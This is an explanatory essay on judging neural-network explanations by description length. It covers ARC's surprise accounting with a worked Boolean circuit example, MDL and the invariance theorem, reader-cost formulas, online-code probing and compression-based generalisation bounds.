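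ARC proposes assuming there is no structure unless someone points some out. The result is a heuristic explanation, which gives a best estimate instead of a bound and can be revised. For the networks that find the largest number, ARC reports that a heuristic version of the cubic proof gives estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' lower bounds are.

An experiment by Gross and colleagues shows the appeal and the risk of this approach. They replaced the leftover entries of the four attention matrices with random values from the same distribution. The largest difference then averaged 1.31, much closer to the true value of 1.85 than any of the bounds that take little compute. But the true value was about four standard deviations above the random average, so the leftovers contained some structure, and treating them as random understated the error.

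### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

A heuristic explanation has no proof whose length one could count. ARC instead measures it in bits, with a method it calls surprise accounting:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

An event with probability p has a surprise of −log₂ p bits, which is also its code length. The surprise of an explanation depends on how many things must be true of the network for the explanation to apply. The surprise of the behaviour given the explanation depends on how unlikely the behaviour still is once those things are known.

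ARC's example is a Boolean circuit whose two halves read the same eight inputs and feed a final OR gate. Each half is a tree of seven AND and OR gates. Some connections also have NOT gates. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 combinations of input values.

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs could as easily have been FALSE as TRUE, so the total surprise is 256 bits. The explanation can start with the final gate being OR rather than AND, which has a surprise of 1 bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so the remaining surprise in the outputs is 256 × log₂(1/0.75) = 106.25 bits.

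At each of the eight pairs of corresponding inputs, exactly one half has a NOT gate. At each of the seven later pairs of connections, both halves have a NOT gate or neither does. These 15 coincidences add 15 bits. They make corresponding signals in the two halves tend to disagree. The correlation is −1 at the inputs and shrinks by a factor of two at each layer, because a pair of matching gates eliminates it and a pair of opposite gates preserves it. At the final gate it is −0.125, which raises the probability of TRUE to 0.78125.

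The last pattern is that every AND gate in one half corresponds to an OR gate in the other, which adds 7 bits to the explanation. Together, the patterns imply that one half is the negation of the other, so for every input one of them is TRUE and no surprise remains.

| Explanation | Its own surprise | Remaining surprise | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
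| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The NOT gates hardly improve the total except in combination with the final pattern, so a search that adds one observation at a time could easily discard them.

ARC applies the same standard to a network that has memorised facts. A lookup table is an acceptable explanation of its behaviour unless another explanation has a lower total surprise.

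In this example, the output is known from the start to be always TRUE, but people trying to rule out dangerous behaviour in a network don't have that knowledge. When asked about this in the comments, the author suggested starting from a claim that sampling can support, such as that the behaviour occurs less than once in a million inputs. The next steps would be to find the explanation with the lowest total surprise and calculate how likely the behaviour is under that explanation. The 23-bit explanation would probably also be the best one for "TRUE on at least 99% of inputs", and it shows that the other 1% are TRUE as well.

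### Comparison with description length

Another reader asked how surprise accounting differs from MDL. The author replied that the two share a basic idea but address different problems. MDL selects a model for a dataset. Given the 256 inputs, each paired with TRUE, it would select a circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE. Surprise accounting keeps the original circuit and evaluates an explanation of its behaviour.

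This difference remains when we treat the circuit's behaviour as the data. If B is the list of 256 outputs, "always TRUE" minimises L(E) + L(B|E) because it takes only a few bits and needs no corrections, but it leaves out the gates. As with a small network trained to imitate a large one, the remedy is to write explanations in a language that can only describe the original's parts.

Suppose the receiver knows the shape of the circuit but not which gates it contains, and the code gives each fact about the gates a length that matches its probability in a random circuit. The sender needs 1 bit to convey that the final gate is OR, 15 for the pattern of NOT gates and 7 for the pattern of AND and OR gates. The receiver can then work out that every output is TRUE. The two-part total is 23 bits, which matches the surprise accounting total in the table, and the totals for the other rows match too.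 Surprise accounting is therefore a form of MDL when this code is used.

The same language allows the sender to list the entire circuit. The circuit has 15 gates and 30 connections that may carry a NOT, so the list takes 45 bits, and the receiver can then run the circuit on all 256 inputs. By this count, the list is a better explanation than either of the 107-bit ones, even though it offers no insight. Surprise accounting doesn't count the computation needed to get from the facts to the conclusion, which is most of what proof length measures.

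### Where the probabilities come from

Every figure in the example depends on a reference class, the set of random circuits with which the real circuit is compared. Noticing the OR gate takes 1 bit only if AND and OR are the only options and are equally likely. If the gate were equally likely to be any of the 16 functions of two inputs, noticing it would take 4 bits. The author acknowledged in the comments that the choice of reference class is somewhat arbitrary and that this is an obstacle to a formal theory. The choice is harder for a neural network because training has shaped its weights. Partly for this reason, ARC expects to have to fit the explanation while the network trains.

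Even with a fixed reference class, the total depends on how one words the pattern. The total of 23 bits is not the minimum, although ARC, which built the circuit by negating a random half, concluded that there was no further structure to exploit. The output is TRUE unless both halves are FALSE. Given the final OR and the pattern of NOT gates, each pair of corresponding gates therefore has to avoid only one of its four combinations: both AND, or both OR if an odd number of NOT gates lies between the pair and the output. A random pair does so with probability 3/4, which is a surprise of 0.415 bits. Seven pairs take 2.9 bits instead of 7, so the total falls to 18.9 bits.

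That version is still a real explanation, because it identifies the feature of the gates that matters. A more extreme version would be "this is one of the circuits that always output TRUE". Its surprise in the same reference class is at most 18.9 bits, and it leaves nothing unexplained, but it only restates the fact to be explained. The formula for total surprise does not exclude it, so surprise accounting also needs a rule for which facts an explanation may use.

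The author also wants to allow explanations that combine several reference classes or use subjective ones without exact probabilities. This would suit the informal way people reason about networks, but it would break the equivalence with MDL, which requires a code fixed in advance.

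## How the description language and the human reader change the verdict

Every total so far has depended on an agreed description language. One can therefore object that "the shortest explanation" is only the shortest in that language, and that someone using a different language would have chosen a different explanation.

The usual answer is the invariance theorem. Switching from one general-purpose language to another changes the length of a string's shortest program by at most a constant. Putting an interpreter for language 2, written in language 1, in front of the shortest program in language 2 gives a program in language 1 that prints the same string. The shortest program in language 1 is therefore longer than the shortest in language 2 by at most the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction with an interpreter for language 1 written in language 2.

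This guarantees a ranking only if the gap is large. Suppose one explanation is g bits shorter than its rival in language 1. Moving to language 2 could lengthen the first by the length of one interpreter and shorten the second by the length of the other, so the order is certain to stay the same only if g exceeds the sum of the two lengths. Two interpreters of 10,000 bits each would be tiny, at about 1,250 characters each, but they require a gap of more than 20,000 bits. The circuits A and B compared earlier, with 68 and 200 edges, differ by 2,370 bits at c = 10, which is too little to guarantee their order.

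In statistics, the constant difference between description languages matters less as the data grow. Adding prompts doesn't help in the same way here, because it lengthens the corrections but leaves the length of the explanation, L(E), unchanged. If two explanations make the same errors, the gap between their totals stays the same for any number of prompts, so the choice of language matters just as much. If one makes fewer errors, it will have the lower total in every language given enough prompts, but because of its accuracy rather than its brevity.

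The theorem also applies only to general-purpose languages, not to a code for subsets of edges or a menu of head types. An explanation that such a code cannot express has no length in that code.

### One tie, four languages

Méloux and colleagues matched two XOR algorithms to the same small network, and which one has the shorter description can depend on the language. Suppose a language describes an algorithm gate by gate, with 2 bits for the gate's type and 3 bits for each of its two inputs (a NOT gate repeats its single input). A language with all 16 two-input gates needs 4 bits for the type instead of 2. The table gives the fewest gates that produce each algorithm's intermediate values and its output.

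| Available gates | "Not both" and "at least one" | "Only the first" or "only the second" |
|---|---|---|
| AND, OR, NOT | 4 gates, 32 bits | 5 gates, 40 bits |
| The same, plus "not both" | 3 gates, 24 bits | 4 gates, 32 bits |
| AND, OR, NOT, plus "x but not y" | 4 gates, 32 bits | 3 gates, 24 bits |
| All 16 two-input gates | 3 gates, 30 bits | 3 gates, 30 bits |

The network is the same in every row. Adding one gate to the vocabulary is enough to reverse the order.

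The simplest reply is to fix the language before looking at the network. This stops a researcher from giving a favourite explanation a one-bit codeword, but it doesn't make the language good. A team that chose the gates in the second row would favour "not both" in every XOR network it studied.

Reporting the ranking in several languages shows how much it depends on the choice of language. For XOR, no ranking holds across languages. Other rankings are much more stable. Describing the 26 indirect-object heads by role took 173 bits, while describing them by their weights took 41 million. In a language without the eight roles, the sender would first have to define them, but could do this with the weights of one example head per role, which takes 12.6 million bits. The description by role would still be shorter, although the sender would need extra bits to correct heads that differ from their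 example.

The sender can also use a code that is never much worse than the best language on a list. For example, the first bit of the message can indicate whether the rest uses the gates in the second or the third row. Each algorithm then takes at most one bit more than in the better of the two languages. Both XOR algorithms take 25 bits, so they tie again.

Gauderis and colleagues mention a more general code of this kind, normalised maximum likelihood, which minimises the worst-case number of extra bits compared with the best member of a family of hypotheses. A researcher can combine it with a "luckiness function", which favours the hypotheses she hopes will fit, such as sparse ones. If they don't fit, the message is longer than necessary, but the worst-case guarantee still holds. The guarantee limits only the number of extra bits, so it doesn't settle which of two explanations is right.

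### Counting the reader's work

A description language can be unreadable even if everyone agrees on it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that turning a file into a zip archive does not obviously help anyone understand it. They argue that the best explanation depends on the concepts and expectations the reader starts with. They say it also depends on the reader's purpose, because someone who wants to steer a model roughly can accept less precision than someone who wants a guarantee about its behaviour.

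Gauderis and colleagues try to put the reader into the formula. They represent a network as a wiring diagram D, made of boxes and wires, together with the function f that each box computes. The reader has a kind of dictionary I, which takes what a box computes and returns a description in human terms. The total is

L(M, I) = L(D) + Σ_f L(f) + L(I),

where M is the decomposed network and L(I) covers only the dictionary entries needed for its boxes. The first two terms are the representation cost, and the last is the interpretation cost.

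They add a consistency condition, which requires the label a box gets from its place in the diagram to match the label it gets from what it computes. Without it, two boxes that compute the same thing could receive different labels, and nobody would notice a label that misdescribes its box.

Gauderis and colleagues calculate by hand how many bits are needed to represent a small linear classifier. The classifier takes 64 numbers as input and gives scores for two animals and two colours. Each weight needs 8 bits, and each box or wire needs 16.

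| Decomposition | Boxes and wires | Weights | Representation cost (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single matrix | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Animal and colour parts share an intermediate step | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| The colour part no longer reads that step | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |
| The two animal matrices merged | 7 | 128 | 1,136 |

Their example stops at the third row, which separates the two tasks. But because the classifier is linear, you can multiply the two remaining animal matrices into one, which gives the fourth row. That description is by far the shortest, and it omits the intermediate step. They also require that a reader be able to rebuild every component. This would exclude the merger, but only if the reader has already decided that the intermediate step is a component.

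### What is proved and what is assumed

Gauderis and colleagues prove that L(M, I) is an upper bound on the length of the shortest version of the explanation. The reader produces the explanation by applying the dictionary to the network's function, so describing the explanation takes no more bits than describing the function and the dictionary. Describing the function, in turn, takes no more bits than describing the boxes and how they connect. Both steps hold only up to an additive constant. Lowering L(M, I) does not guarantee a shorter explanation, because an upper bound can fall while the quantity it bounds stays the same.

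Under their parsimony criterion, a decomposition with a lower representation cost does not raise the total exactly when the interpretation cost rises by no more than the representation cost falls. This follows from the definition by subtraction. Moving from the second row of the table to the third saves 80 bits, so it is worthwhile unless the new parts take over 80 bits more to interpret. The criterion is hard to apply because nobody has measured a person's interpretation cost in bits.

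To get around this, Gauderis and colleagues assume that whenever one decomposition takes fewer bits than another, it is no harder for a human to interpret. They call a code with this property comonotonic, and they prove that with it, every compression that preserves the network's function satisfies the parsimony criterion. The proof is immediate because the interpretation cost can't rise when the representation cost falls, so the only uncertainty is whether such a code exists.

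They suggest giving short codewords to representations that people tend to find readable, such as sparse, low-dimensional or hierarchical ones. Independent additivity, the requirement that people can read SAE features one at a time, has the same purpose. But they give no evidence that any particular code ranks decompositions as people would, and they acknowledge that the code in their own example is not comonotonic. They also describe how the assumption can fail, for instance when a compression replaces parts that line up linearly with human concepts with nonlinear ones.

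A diagram of simple boxes could also be too large to read. Gauderis and colleagues respond with a theorem that every efficiently computable function can be split into a polynomial number of functions of a few variables each, and can be approximated by deep networks of polynomial size. But the theorem does not show that a given trained network computes its outputs in those steps, and a polynomial number of boxes may still be far more than anyone can study.

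Gauderis and colleagues report no experiment, but they cite earlier work, including the sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues, in which compression produced readable parts. A direct test would be to give people several decompositions of the same network and check whether the ones with shorter codes let them predict its behaviour sooner or more accurately.

### Concepts that people may not be able to learn

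A comonotonic code can exist only if the parts of a network have human interpretations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that they do, and call this the principle of explanatory optimism. In its strong form, everything important for an intelligence's behaviour is understandable to humans, provided the intelligence has "implicit explanatory knowledge" of a certain complexity class. The weak form replaces "everything" with "most".

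The conjecture would be false if networks relied heavily on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which matter for the network's computation but which nobody can translate into human terms. In the formula of Gauderis and colleagues, such a concept would be a box with no short entry in anyone's dictionary. Many of a network's other concepts may be unfamiliar to people, who could still learn them with effort or a good translation.

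Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the principle to the idea that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, but they don't argue that the principle is true. They ask for future work to make it precise and prove or refute it. If the weak form is false, they think researchers in mechanistic interpretability should consider working on something else.

The hypothesis would be hard to refute. A network that nobody has explained is not a counterexample to the strong form, which allows people as much time as they need, memory aids and well-made explanations. Evidence against the weak form would have to show that certain concepts drive most of a network's behaviour, and that people still can't use those concepts to predict it after long and careful teaching. Even then, because nobody has defined the complexity classes yet, a defender could reply that the network belongs to a higher one.

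Gauderis and colleagues argue that, with a comonotonic code, the absence of a successful compression indicates that the parts have no simpler interpretation. In practice, a researcher would know only that her search had found no such compression. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the shortest circuit is very hard to find.

### Measuring how easily a concept can be read

Part of the effort of interpreting a network is connecting its activations with a concept that people already have. Researchers have measured this part with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a label, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations. A probe's accuracy can be misleading, because a large enough probe may memorise the answers instead of finding them in the activations. Voita and Titov therefore judged probes by code length in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description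 Length* (2020).

One could send the labels with a two-part code, which first states the probe's weights, but the length would then depend on how precisely the sender rounds them. The online code, also called the prequential code, avoids this. The sender and receiver both have the activations, and they agree on the probe's starting weights and on how to train it. They then proceed in blocks:

1. The sender transmits the labels of the first block with a code that treats all labels as equally likely.
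2. Both sides train identical probes on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender transmits the next block, using the probe's predicted probabilities as the code.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until the receiver has every label.

With V possible labels and m₁ examples in the first block, the length is

L_online = m₁ log₂ V − Σ_t log₂ p_t(labels of block t + 1),

where p_t is the probability given by a probe trained on the first t blocks. As Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, the sender never transmits any weights, but the receiver ends up with the trained model anyway.

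The invented example below has 800 words and eight possible labels. In the control task, each distinct word has a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so the probe can only succeed by memorising each word's label.

| Words sent | Part of speech, bits per label | Random labels, bits per label |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Next 100 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| Next 200 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
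| Last 400 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Total bits | 490 | 1,500 |

After training on all 800 words, a large probe might be almost perfect on both tasks, so its accuracy would not distinguish them. The online code length does distinguish them, because it includes the bits used to encode the labels while the probe was still learning. If the activations represent a property clearly, the probe can learn it from a few examples.

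The code length depends on the probe's architecture, the training procedure and the order of the examples, so the choice of description language matters here too. A short code shows only that the property is easy to read from the activations, not that the network uses it.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, apply the online code to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. They want to distinguish an ability that the model already had in latent form from one that it had to learn. For n training examples, they define

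excess description length = L_online − n · (average loss on new examples after training).

The difference is the information the model has learned and can use on new data. Drawing out a latent ability should take little of this information, much as a probe needs few bits to read a clearly represented property. This is mainly theory so far, and Donoway and colleagues illustrate it with toy models.

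Yang and colleagues use regret, which is similar to excess description length but subtracts the loss on the training examples instead of new ones. Regret therefore includes memorisation, which excess description length leaves out. For example, the online code for 1,000 random yes/no labels takes about 1,000 bits. If a network then memorises them all, its regret is about 1,000 bits. But if it remains unsure about new examples, as it should, its loss on them is still 1 bit each, so the excess description length is about zero.

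### Maps that can find anything

A probe can be so flexible that its result reveals nothing about the network. The same problem affects tests that match a network's activations to the steps of a proposed algorithm. According to Gauderis and colleagues, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) concludes that any algorithm can be mapped onto any decomposition of a network unless one assumes that representations are linear.

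If every input produces a different activation vector, an unrestricted map can recover the input from the vector and then compute any step of the algorithm. For a network that adds two numbers, such a map could produce the carry digit by doing the addition itself, even if the network adds by some other method. This goes beyond the many valid explanations that Méloux and colleagues found, because here an explanation can pass the test whatever the network does.

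Including the map in the message is a partial remedy. A table that gives the carry for each of 1,000 activation vectors takes about 990 bits, the same as sending the carries themselves, so it saves nothing. A linear map from 768 activations to one yes/no answer has 769 numbers, or 6,152 bits at 8 bits each. If its answers are always correct, it is shorter than the table for more than about 6,200 sums. A flexible map with a short description could still pass, such as a program that recovers the two numbers and adds them. Restricting the language to linear maps excludes such programs, but it also misses any concept that the network represents nonlinearly.

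Programs of this kind can also take a long time to run, and code lengths do not count that computation, as with the 45-bit list of gates in ARC's example. Gauderis and colleagues note that standard measures of complexity assume unlimited computing power and so model human readers poorly. They mention epiplexity as an alternative. This measure, proposed in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract. They leave applying such a measure to explanations for future work.

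### Why a short explanation might be right

Even with a suitable language and reader, one can ask why brevity should count in favour of an explanation. Part of the answer doesn't require the world to be simple. Suppose an explanation mispredicts the network on a fraction ε of all prompts. The probability that it gets N randomly drawn prompts right is (1 − ε)^N, which is at most e^(−εN). Now choose a small total probability δ of being misled, and give each explanation of L bits a share of δ · 2^(−L). By Kraft's inequality, the shares add up to no more than δ. Setting e^(−εN) equal to an explanation's share gives

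ε = (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / N.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every explanation that makes no mistakes on the N prompts has an error rate no higher than this.

A 68-edge circuit at c = 20 took 2,057 bits to describe. If a circuit with a description of that length makes no mistakes on 100,000 random prompts, we can be 95% confident that it is wrong on at most 1.4% of prompts. With only 1,000 prompts, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The bound holds in any language fixed before the prompts are drawn, though a badly chosen language makes it looser. It covers only the circuit's outputs on similar prompts, so it is not evidence that the explanation describes the network's internal steps.

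Yang and colleagues ask whether a network with a short description does better on new data. They prove that the online code's expected regret is at least the description length of the trained weights, in a code based on the weights that the training procedure tends to produce. The proof assumes that the network fits its training labels almost perfectly and that its weights do not come close to uniquely identifying those labels. They can't check the second assumption directly.

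They then derive a bound on the number of test errors, but as stated it is too loose to be useful. The bound rules out a number of errors only if a random division of the examples into training and test sets would be sufficiently unlikely to produce that many. With m training examples, n test examples and no training errors, the most extreme outcome is that all n test examples are wrong, which has probability 1/(m + n choose n). The theorem's threshold is this probability multiplied by a factor below one half, so even the most extreme outcome is not unlikely enough to rule out. The same is true when there are training errors, so the theorem always allows an error rate of 100%.

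Their experiments are stronger evidence. They trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and compared each network's regret with the gap between its training and test performance. The correlation was 0.92, whether they measured performance by loss or by classification error. An earlier estimate of the information stored in the weights had correlations of only 0.25 and 0.08. Regret was also strongly correlated with the gap for 99 networks on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

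Some of this correlation follows from how the code length is computed. The online code scores each block before the network has trained on it, so its length is a sum of losses on unseen examples. Subtracting the training loss gives roughly the generalisation gap that the code length is meant to predict. The experiments show that one can estimate this gap without a separate test set, but they are not independent evidence that short descriptions generalise.

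### Shorthand and laws

*Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) includes an example of compression without insight. Kepler condensed two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations into three laws. A stenographer could also have greatly shortened Brahe's catalogue by rewriting it in shorthand, but this would not have helped anyone understand the planets better.

They argue that understanding something means having a mental model of how its parts depend on each other. Such a model lets a person predict things they would otherwise have to store separately, so compression is a by-product of understanding. This argument is philosophical, not experimental, and others equate compression with understanding. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin wrote that "comprehension is compression", and the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld defends a version of that view.

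Description length can distinguish Kepler's laws from a stenographer's shorthand if the data keep growing. Shorthand that halves the length of this year's entries will do the same for next year's, so each new entry still adds half its original length. Kepler's laws stay the same length, and each new observation adds only the bits needed to record its small difference from the predicted value. One can test an explanation of a network in the same way, by adding new prompts and measuring how fast the total description length grows.

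Queloz and Beckmann also argue that people want short explanations for social reasons. We use signs of understanding to decide whom to trust and whom to learn from, so an explanation has to be easy to demonstrate and pass on. A system trained only to predict doesn't have to demonstrate or pass on explanations, and may end up with what they call "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complex to read. If they are right, nothing in ordinary training pushes a network towards the kind of simplicity people look for, and a comonotonic code is harder to assume.

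### Simplicity among other virtues

*Evaluating Explanations*, by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, draws on the philosophy of science and treats simplicity as one of about a dozen explanatory virtues. It divides simplicity into three measures that can rank explanations differently. Parsimony is the number of things an explanation refers to, conciseness is its description length, and complexity is the length of the shortest program that generates it. For SAEs, L0 measures parsimony, while the MDL approach uses conciseness instead. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider it an open question which measure of simplicity is right for interpretability.

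Several of the other virtues turn out to be related to code length. An explanation is "hard to vary" if small edits only make it worse, which the paper expresses as a local maximum of

log P(data | E) − k(E),

where k(E) is a measure of complexity. With description length as that measure and logarithms to base 2, this is the two-part total with its sign reversed. A hard-to-vary explanation is then one that no small edit can shorten in total. Fruitfulness is the probability that an explanation gives to data nobody had when they devised it, so one can measure it by coding new prompts.

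Another virtue, co-explanation, is the ability to account for several observations together better than for each separately. *Evaluating Explanations* rates circuit research poorly on this, because most of it studies one circuit at a time and gives no credit when two tasks share components. The ratings are the authors' own judgements, but the criticism applies to how researchers count bits. Suppose five tasks all rely on the same attention head, whose weights take 1.6 million bits. Five separate explanations include those bits five times, for a total of 8 million, while a joint explanation includes them once. A circuit with a slightly longer description than its rival on one task could therefore be part of the shortest explanation of all five.
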